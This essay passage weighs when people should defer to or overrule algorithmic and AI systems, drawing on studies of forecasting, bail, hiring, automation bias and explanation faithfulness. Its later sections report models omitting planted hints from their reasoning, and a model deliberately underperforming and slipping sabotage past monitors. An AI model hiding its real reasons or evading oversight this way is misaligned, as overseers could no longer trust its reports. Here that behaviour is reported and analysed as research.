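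On a single question, such as today's dose, it can make sense to let a system decide without adopting its probability. Suppose the right dose is either 20 mg or 40 mg, and the pharmacist thinks the two equally likely. A very underconfident system always gives 70% to the right dose. If she knows this, she should be certain of whichever dose gets 70%, so she shouldn't adopt the figure as her own. She should still prefer the system's decisions to the ones she would make alone, because the dose it rates more likely is always right.

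An overconfident system can fail the test even with an excellent record. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time but assigns every dose a 99.9% chance of being right. A wrong dose does 100 units of harm, and a perfect check is worthwhile if it prevents more than 1 unit on average. By the system's probabilities, a check prevents only 0.1 units, so it would skip them all. A check actually prevents 5 units on average. The pharmacist, who is only 80% sure of her own doses, would check every time and do better. She has good reason to let this system propose doses, but no reason to let it decide which ones to check.

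You can defer to a system on some questions and not others. Dorst and colleagues mention a forecaster whom you trust about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Similarly, an AI system can deserve deference about the dose of a common drug, less about the dose of a rare one, and none about when the system itself needs checking.

### When an answer discredits its source

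So far the pharmacist has judged the system by its record and the information it had. According to the *independence principle*, from the philosophical debate on disagreement, when she decides how far to trust someone on a disputed question, she should set aside the reasoning behind her own answer to that question. So she can't dismiss the system on the grounds that 20 mg is wrong. Otherwise anyone could dismiss any opponent just for disagreeing.

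Under the principle, she can still use the fact that she disagrees with the system. She lowered her confidence in it earlier because she is usually right about 80% of such plans, and a colleague who had never seen her calculation could have used the same figure. She can also consider the system's history, a missing weight or last night's software update. But she has already counted her disagreement, so she can't use her 40 mg answer as further evidence that the system is wrong.

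David Christensen's restaurant case illustrates the principle. Two friends divide a bill in their heads and get slightly different shares. *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* stresses that they have the same evidence, since everything relevant is in the sum, and know from past results that they are equally good at such sums. Neither has an independent reason to think the other made the mistake. Many philosophers conclude that both should become much less confident in their answers until they have checked.

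In the extreme version, one friend gives a share larger than the whole bill. In Grundmann's retelling, five friends split a bill of 242 euros. One works out that each share is about 48 euros, and Paul says 450. It seems reasonable to reject Paul's answer at once, even if he is usually just as good at arithmetic.

You can reject Paul's answer of 450 without trusting the disputed division, because a share of a bill can't be larger than the whole bill. People almost never get this wrong, and Paul would presumably agree if somebody pointed it out. So something is wrong with 450 as a share of this bill, though Paul may have been answering another question or using another currency. Whether 48 is right still depends on the division.

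An output for the pharmacist could fail in the same way. If the system returned a total of 20 mg a day, made up of three doses of 20 mg, she could reject the plan without knowing any pharmacology, because one of its numbers must be wrong or mean something other than it seems to. She couldn't use this output as it stands, but she would have learned nothing about whether 40 mg was right.

Grundmann applies a similar test to eight absurd judgments by supposed experts. He finds that a layperson can reject six of them for reasons from outside the expert's field, such as logic or what other experts think. For instance, if a forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, someone who knows no meteorology can object on physical grounds.

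The hardest case is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann thinks most patients could reject the prescription because they would have heard of such treatments if doctors used them. But he accepts that a patient in an isolated community, with no access to other medical opinion, might have to believe the doctor, though perhaps not take the pills without a second opinion.

That is hard to accept, because even an isolated patient has some idea of what pills do to people. Prescriptions that strike such a patient as insane are surely far more common among doctors' mistakes than among their correct prescriptions, so the patient's impression is evidence of a mistake. Grundmann has to give it no weight because he treats the patient's own medical reasons as fully undercut.

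His worry about relying on such impressions is still serious, because some correct answers strike almost everyone as absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors. A player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the player switch to the remaining one. Grundmann cites research in which an average of about 85% of people didn't switch, since the two remaining doors seem equally good. But the first pick is right only one time in three, so switching wins two times in three.

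He gives another example that anyone can check. Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator, and someone makes it 12 metres longer and raises it evenly off the ground. The gap is 1.9 metres, though people tend to expect hardly any. It equals the extra length divided by 2π, whatever the size of the planet.

If an AI system gave these answers without explanation, many people would think it had blundered, as commentators did when they misjudged AlphaGo's slack-looking moves. Their objections to the answers would feel as solid as the objection to Paul's 450 euros. But "there are two doors left, so the chances are even" is the very reasoning in dispute, and people often get this kind of reasoning wrong. Grundmann adds that experts' correct views are especially likely to feel false to others, since new findings often conflict with what people already believe, and that people who know little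 about a subject tend to overrate their grasp of it.

It is therefore reasonable to reject an answer as absurd only if it breaks a rule that the system's own answer depends on, or one that people hardly ever get wrong. The pharmacist has no such objection to 20 mg. "Nobody prescribes it like this" is a view about how to dose the drug, which is what she and the system disagree about.

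## Do results improve when people overrule a system?

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas usually did as well or better. He also gave the best-known example of when to set a formula aside. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that there is a 90% chance he will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so it would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate.

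The broken leg is an example of *private information*, a relevant fact that the person has and the system lacks. The pharmacist would also have private information if she had just learned that the lab mixed up Tuesday's kidney samples.

People too often think they have found an exception that justifies overruling a formula. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviews studies in which clinicians could see a formula's conclusion and depart from it. The clinicians made more wrong corrections than right ones.

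For example, suppose that over 1,000 evenings the formula always predicts that the professor will go out, and it is right on 900. On ten of the other 100, he stays at home with his leg in plaster. A forecaster who overrules the formula on just those ten evenings is right on 910. If she also overrules it on 100 evenings when he looked tired, and he goes out anyway on 80 of them, she loses 80 right predictions and gains 20, which leaves her with 850. His tiredness was real evidence, because it doubled the chance that he would stay at home from 10% to 20%, but he was still much more likely to go out.

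### Sales forecasts

Sales forecasting offers some of the clearest field evidence on overruling software, because a month later the company can compare both the software's forecast and the planner's with actual sales.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers of food, drugs and cleaning products, all based in Britain. Software forecast demand for each product from its past sales, and planners could then change the figure. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper from the same project, reports that the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer, which had to make over 26,000 forecasts a week, changed only 8% to 14%, depending on the product group.

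At the three manufacturers, the changes cut the average gap between forecast and sales, measured as a percentage of sales, by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes usually helped, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecast worse. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580. If the companies had allowed only downward changes, the average gap would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

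Fildes and Goodwin think that large changes did well because planners make them only when they have reliable information, knowing that senior managers will notice a big change that goes wrong. Planners often make small changes to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then tire and accept the rest with little scrutiny. Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor record of upward changes on optimism about what a promotion or a price cut will achieve.

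These explanations fit the pattern, but the size and direction of a change don't show why the planner made it. Fildes and Goodwin also ran a survey in which 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons for changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

At the retailer, upward changes seemed to more than double the error, from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand, rather than expected sales. If the software forecast sales of 500, they might deliberately enter 550. This is the same kind of mismatch as the one between the pharmacist's long-term dose and the system's starting dose. It was still a problem, because the planners called their figures "forecasts" and a colleague could easily take 550 for the expected sales.

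In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

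Laboratory experiments have had similar results. In the 2006 paper, Fildes and colleagues describe experiments in which people changed statistical forecasts without any extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random ups and downs. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept making changes even though a display showed that this was costing them money. But when people knew of a coming event that the software had not included, such as a promotion, their changes usually helped, provided the information was reliable and random variation didn't obscure the event's effect.

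### From accuracy to profit

A more accurate forecast is useful to a shop only if it leads to better decisions about stock, so two field experiments measured profit instead. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This may be because a newer product has a shorter sales history for a tool to learn from, which makes the merchant's knowledge more useful.

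In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change a forecast before an inventory algorithm used it. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that these changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation without human intervention.

The two experiments took place at different times and may have differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of where the merchants intervened. It may still be right that people should correct a system's inputs and leave its outputs alone, which fits Lange's suggestion that a user with new information should give it to the system and ask again. Kesavan and colleagues also stress that better forecasts don't necessarily mean higher profits, which is a reason to be careful with studies that measure only accuracy.

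### Hiring against a test

A company doesn't learn how well the applicants it rejected would have done in the job, which makes it harder to find out whether a manager was right to overrule a hiring test.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers were supposed to consider the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The data cover 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after the firms introduced the questionnaire. The study counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

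The firms cared a lot about how long people stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed 6% to 7% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants.

Overruling the test also removed much of its benefit. The researchers estimated that introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

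Some apparent exceptions may not have been the manager's choice. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so if every green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, it looked like an exception. The result held when they considered only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened. They also found no sign that managers had chosen faster workers over more loyal ones, since exceptions weren't associated with higher output per hour in the six firms with data on output.

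Hoffman and colleagues also found a partial substitute for the missing outcomes in applicants whom managers first passed over but hired from the same pool in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed about 4% longer than yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. Some managers probably did spot good people whom the test had marked down, but not often enough to make up for their other exceptions.

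### Bail decisions

The missing outcomes are a bigger problem in bail cases. If a judge detains a man whom an algorithm would have released, nobody will find out whether he would have turned up in court. Researchers who looked only at the people judges released would leave out the cases where a judge was stricter than the algorithm.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated outcomes they couldn't observe, using 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for something new, which the researchers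 call misconduct.

Within any shift, chance largely determined which judge got a case, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases show roughly how much misconduct there would be if nobody were detained. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in a given group went free. The estimate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would have released. Repeating this at different cut-offs gave the misconduct rate the algorithm alone would have produced at any release rate.

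They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Otherwise a lenient judge could look bad at predicting misconduct just because she released more people.

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

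These results depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. When the researchers ignored it and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The results also depend on the trend across judges continuing up to full release, although they were similar when the researchers drew the trend in other ways.

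The judges might also have had aims other than preventing misconduct. The researchers tried counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only arrests for violent crimes, and the results hardly changed. But if some judges were pursuing aims the law doesn't allow, their poor results wouldn't show that they were bad at predicting.

The hospital would find it hard to act on a result like this. Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the six. If the same were true of pharmacists, the hospital could know that a few of them overruled the system well without knowing whether this pharmacist was one of them.

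People may also follow or overrule a recommendation because of how the decision could affect them personally. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges expect from a decision, for instance because a judge can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges returned to their old habits shortly afterwards. If a pharmacist accepts the 20 mg because nobody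 gets blamed for following the system, the acceptance is little evidence that the dose is right.

### What the better judges knew

The better judges in the 2023 study overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar backgrounds and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the judges differed in how they used private information, although they call the evidence for this suggestive.

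Every judge had much of that information. Bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges usually decided beforehand from a written report. It included facts the algorithm didn't use, such as the exact charges, where the defendant lived and any warnings from a court officer. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to some facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the officers' warnings.

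The less accurate judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing a case in which someone on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk. This had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate. A pharmacist would be making the same mistake if they started doubling the system's low doses because one patient was badly undertreated last week.

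So private information can make decisions worse. The judges who were good at overruling had much the same facts as the rest but were better at telling which ones mattered.

### The screeners who caught wrong scores

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a chance to see whether people notice when a system is wrong. In August 2016 the county began using an algorithm to help screeners at a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. It gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. A fault caused some of the records to come through as zeros, so the screeners sometimes saw the wrong score.

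*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the score should have been higher, and around 30% if it was correct or should have been lower.

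Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. Even so, screeners sent only 66% of these calls for investigation. They sent 57% of the calls that were labelled by mistake, so they resisted wrong labels somewhat more often but still accepted most of them.

The screeners may not have noticed that anything was wrong with a score. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. If they relied mostly on what they heard and read and gave the score only some weight, they would produce the same pattern, because the correct score was based on many of the same records. Whether they noticed the errors makes no difference to the children, but it affects what an employer should expect from staff who have never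 worked without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this question but don't claim to know the answer.

The recalculated score is also only what the algorithm should have shown, and it could be wrong about the child. The investigations that followed provide better evidence. Among the calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that screeners sent for investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the other families. But social workers visit only if a screener sends the call on, so nobody knows how many children at risk were among the calls the screeners turned down.

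Three of the groups that successfully overruled a system in these studies could, at least in principle, point to a particular fact that it didn't have or had wrong. The screeners had the right records when the algorithm had the wrong ones. The better judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm left out, and the experimental subjects who improved on a sales forecast knew about a coming event. The merchants who did well with growing products may be another example, but the experiment doesn't show what they knew.

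The mixed-up kidney samples would be a fact of this kind. "She looks stronger than her chart suggests" may also be true, but it is more like the professor looking tired. The pharmacist has probably never counted how often patients like that need the higher dose.

Most of the systems in these studies are simple by current standards. The sales software extrapolated past sales, and the bail algorithm added up points for things like age and previous convictions. So the results are better evidence about people than about present-day AI. A newer system may read the notes that gave the better judges their advantage, which would leave fewer cases where a person knows something important that the system doesn't. It may also make kinds of errors that the screeners and judges never had to deal with.

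### Doctors who receive wrong advice

People can also fail to overrule a system when they should. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, such as ordering an unnecessary test because the system recommended it, from errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

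Experimenters can measure automation bias directly by giving people wrong advice on cases with a known answer. Unlike the bail and hiring studies, these trials have no missing outcomes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

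The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, so even they misjudged most of the cases with a wrong suggestion. The radiologists were looking at the image itself, so they had access to the evidence against the suggestion.

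In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The doctors with error-free recommendations scored about 85% on average and those with planted errors about 73%, although all had completed AI training that covered how to judge its output critically.

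GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers planted the errors themselves, so this result is mainly about doctors. It is harder to say how much harm automation bias does in ordinary work. In the trial, three of one group's six recommendations were wrong. If the whole 12-point loss came from those three cases, each wrong recommendation lowered the score on its case by about 24 points. With a system that is wrong only 5% of the time, the same loss per error would lower a doctor's average by about 1.2 points. That could still be far too much if the errors are serious, and people who rarely see an error may become worse at catching the next one.

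Wrong advice misled people much less often in the 2026 study of teams answering questions with AI help. Those teams formed their own answer before they took the advice, which may have protected them. But answering questions differs from diagnosing patients in many other ways, so better systems or more careful people may not be the reason for the difference.

### Giving the system too little weight

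The opposite tendency is called *algorithm aversion*. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may stop using it, even when they know it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier studies in which people knowingly gave up some accuracy for control over the result. Giving people a little control made them more willing to use the algorithm.

They also point out that researchers have mostly studied the two tendencies in different settings. Studies of automation bias tend to involve diagnosis, where someone could find the answer, while studies of algorithm aversion tend to involve predicting what people will do. No system can do that perfectly, so anyone who uses one for long will see it fail. If the pharmacist hears about the system's mistakes but not about the plans where it would have corrected her, she could easily come to trust it too little.

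In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the system hadn't used. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses, but seeing the predictions didn't on average, even though the system was accurate enough that it should have helped.

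The researchers trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image and tended to be wrong about the same patients, so the radiologists in effect counted some of the evidence twice.

Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely best to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help. This is an uncomfortable result for hospitals that have a person check every output, but the AI predictions in this experiment came from an image-reading system of several years ago, and radiologists and AI could compare differently now.

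*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision tasks, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

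People who were better than the AI at the start also tended to do better with its help than alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore a machine, which would fit the experienced radiologists in the mammogram trial.

These experiments are older than the systems people use today. If the pattern still holds, people will make results worse on more tasks as systems overtake them. But when both sides see exactly the same material in an experiment, there is little room for private information, which seems to have helped the screeners and the better judges. The pharmacist, whose record is worse than the system's, would probably do harm if she overruled it whenever she felt sure. But the average loss of 0.23 standard deviations is a poor guide to what she should do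 when she has private information, such as a call from the lab about the samples.

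## Does an explanation help people separate errors from better answers?

The pharmacist usually gets no call from the lab, and she wants the system's reason for changing the dose. Suppose the hospital updates the software and the plan comes back with the note "Reduced to 20 mg for poor kidney function." It seems she could judge that reason as she would a colleague's.

For this to work, the note has to be *faithful*, meaning that it describes what actually led to the 20 mg. It also has to help her tell right changes from wrong ones. Either can happen without the other. She may accept a mistake because a faithful account of it sounds sensible, or an invented reason may happen to send her to the right page of the chart.

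### Planting a cause

Researchers can't simply look inside a large AI model to see why it gave an answer, so they add a possible cause and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. For example, they ask a multiple-choice chemistry question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and an explanation that covers only the chemistry omits that probable cause.

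These tests usually examine the *chain of thought*, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints could sway answers without appearing in that working. In 2025 Chen and colleagues reported that when a hint changed a model's answer, the working acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts these findings and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

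Hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their working in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models. It was 79% when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36% when it was a false claim that the model had given the same answer before. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75%, nearly double the 2025 figure, though Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

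A single faithfulness percentage means little unless you know how the researchers scored it. When another AI model judged what counted as acknowledging a hint, the models did so 70% of the time overall. When Young used a different method, the overall rate rose to 83%, and one model's rate rose from 68% to 99%.

The pharmacist would probably see only the final answer, which mentions hints much less often than the workings do. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the workings mentioned the hint, compared with only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but some of the gap may just be brevity, because the prompts asked them to choose an option without asking for reasons.

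A hospital AI system would look up most of its facts in the chart, which may make its explanations less complete. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. They included identically worded signs of the user's views either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, such as emails. When an answer matched those views, every model was less likely to acknowledge the tailoring in its reasoning if the signs had come through the tool. The gap was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

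These signs concerned opinions, so the gap may be different for lab results. But a system could make a similar omission if it copied a 20 mg dose from an old order, then explained the dose with a note about kidneys that didn't mention the order.

### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation which omits a hint may just be incomplete, because a few sentences can't record everything that went into a model's computation. They took cases that the hint test had marked unfaithful and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

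They also had three small models answer each question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two, it stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the formatting or in hidden tags.

This is a fair defence of the explanations, but the pharmacist gets only one note, not 16. If that note leaves out the old order that the system copied, it misleads her, even if the kidneys also played some part.

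Explanations look better when the test is whether they help someone predict what a model will do next. If the kidney note is faithful, it should help an observer predict that a similar patient with healthy kidneys would get a higher dose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on questions about heart disease, income and other subjects. Five other AI models predicted each model's answer to a slightly altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

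gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, for example, the gain would be 9/30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

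But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men despite that principle.

Contradictions like this can occur without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of the two explanations must support a false answer.

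### Harder to monitor

Developers also read a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and how well this works is called the model's *monitorability*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past them.

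Most of these results come from tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that its everyday explanations are false. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

How much a model can now do without writing anything down is more relevant to the pharmacist. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded". If a model doesn't need its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning is less reliable evidence of how it got there. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent set by its reported design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing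 it down. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed that design.

Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less in its more powerful models.

Checking an explanation fully would take several tests, because explanations can fail in different ways. A model may choose an answer first and then write a justification for it. Researchers can expose this by planting hints. The model may also need the extra computing steps that come with writing, while the words themselves mean little. Researchers test for that by altering the text and checking whether performance falls as expected. Finally, the model may hide information in its exact wording, in which case paraphrasing the text should make its answers worse.

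### What to count

Even a faithful note helps the pharmacist only if it changes which outputs she accepts. The hospital could count how many of the system's changes she accepts, but a persuasive note might raise that number for good and bad changes alike. The better measure is how well she discriminates between them:

discrimination = P(accepts, given a right output) − P(accepts, given a wrong output)

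She and the system disagree on 240 plans. The system is right on 190 of them, and she is right on 40 of the other 50. The table shows how many of the 240 patients would get the right dose at different acceptance rates, assuming she accepts wrong outputs equally often whether or not her own dose was right.

| Right outputs she accepts | Wrong outputs she accepts | Discrimination | Right doses out of 240 |
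|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 points | 130 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 points | 175 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 points | 190 |
| 90% | 40% | 50 points | 195 |
| 60% | 10% | 50 points | 150 |

If explanations moved her from the first row to the second, she would get 45 more doses right without getting any better at spotting errors, because she would be deferring more often to a system that is usually right. She would get even more right, 190, if a memo told her to accept every change. So a study in which explanations make people more accurate may show only that explanations make people more compliant.

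She needs some discrimination to get above 190, but discrimination isn't enough by itself. In the last row, she catches nearly all the errors but also rejects 76 good answers. When a system is right in most disagreements, she can reject only a few of its right outputs before she loses more than she gains by catching errors.

### When reasons persuade

In one experiment, adding written rationales to an AI's recommendations made people follow them more often, especially when the AI recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some worked alone, some saw only the AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and others also saw a rationale. Both groups with AI help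 made better decisions than the people working alone.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the experiment by the technology consultancy Okoone, describes the loss as fewer *productive overrides*, in which someone independently checks a persuasive recommendation and rightly rejects it. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected more proposals that a panel of four experts thought worth advancing. According to Okoone, evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, so the rationales probably changed which recommendations people followed more than how many.

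Okoone also claims that the rationales eliminated the benefit of the AI's advice, but Lane and colleagues found that both groups with AI help did better than the people working alone. In both accounts, recommendations with rationales were no more helpful than recommendations alone. The panel's opinion is only a proxy for the right answer, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

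Experience may not protect people from this. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that AI rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

An explanation can also make people reject more outputs without making them better at choosing which ones to reject. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl had an AI system predict from biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Participants read the biographies with highlights on the words the system had relied on. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people overruled the system 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words concerned gender, such as "she", than when they concerned the job, such as "research". Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

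The participants had a good reason to distrust the method, but a prediction that relies on gender can still be right about a particular person. Similarly, if the pharmacist's note showed that the system had used last year's weight, she should trust the dose less, but the mistake would make no difference if the patient's weight had hardly changed. She would need to look up the current weight to know.

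Some people trust a system more after it gives a bad explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a study in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". The paper argues that step-by-step working makes a system seem to reason like a human, and that people defer to it because they already believe AI is superior. It doesn't test this with a new experiment, but it cites research in which nearly every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

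The paper concludes that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons. That seems too sweeping, because it treats reasons that people can check in a minute the same as reasons they can judge only by how convincing they sound.

### Reasons that people can check

Suppose the note instead read, "Kidney clearance was 25 on Tuesday, and the drug's label says to halve the dose below 30." The pharmacist could check both claims against the lab page and the label. If they are true, she has good evidence for 20 mg, even if the system really copied the dose from an old order. A note that read "a cautious dose suits this patient's overall profile" would give her nothing to look up, even if it accurately described what the system did.

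A counterexample can take even less work to check, like the pair (9, 2) that showed the olympiad answer key was incomplete. But it may refute only one of the two answers. If the system cited a maximum dose of 30 mg for patients like hers, the pharmacist would know that 40 mg was wrong but not whether 20 mg was right.

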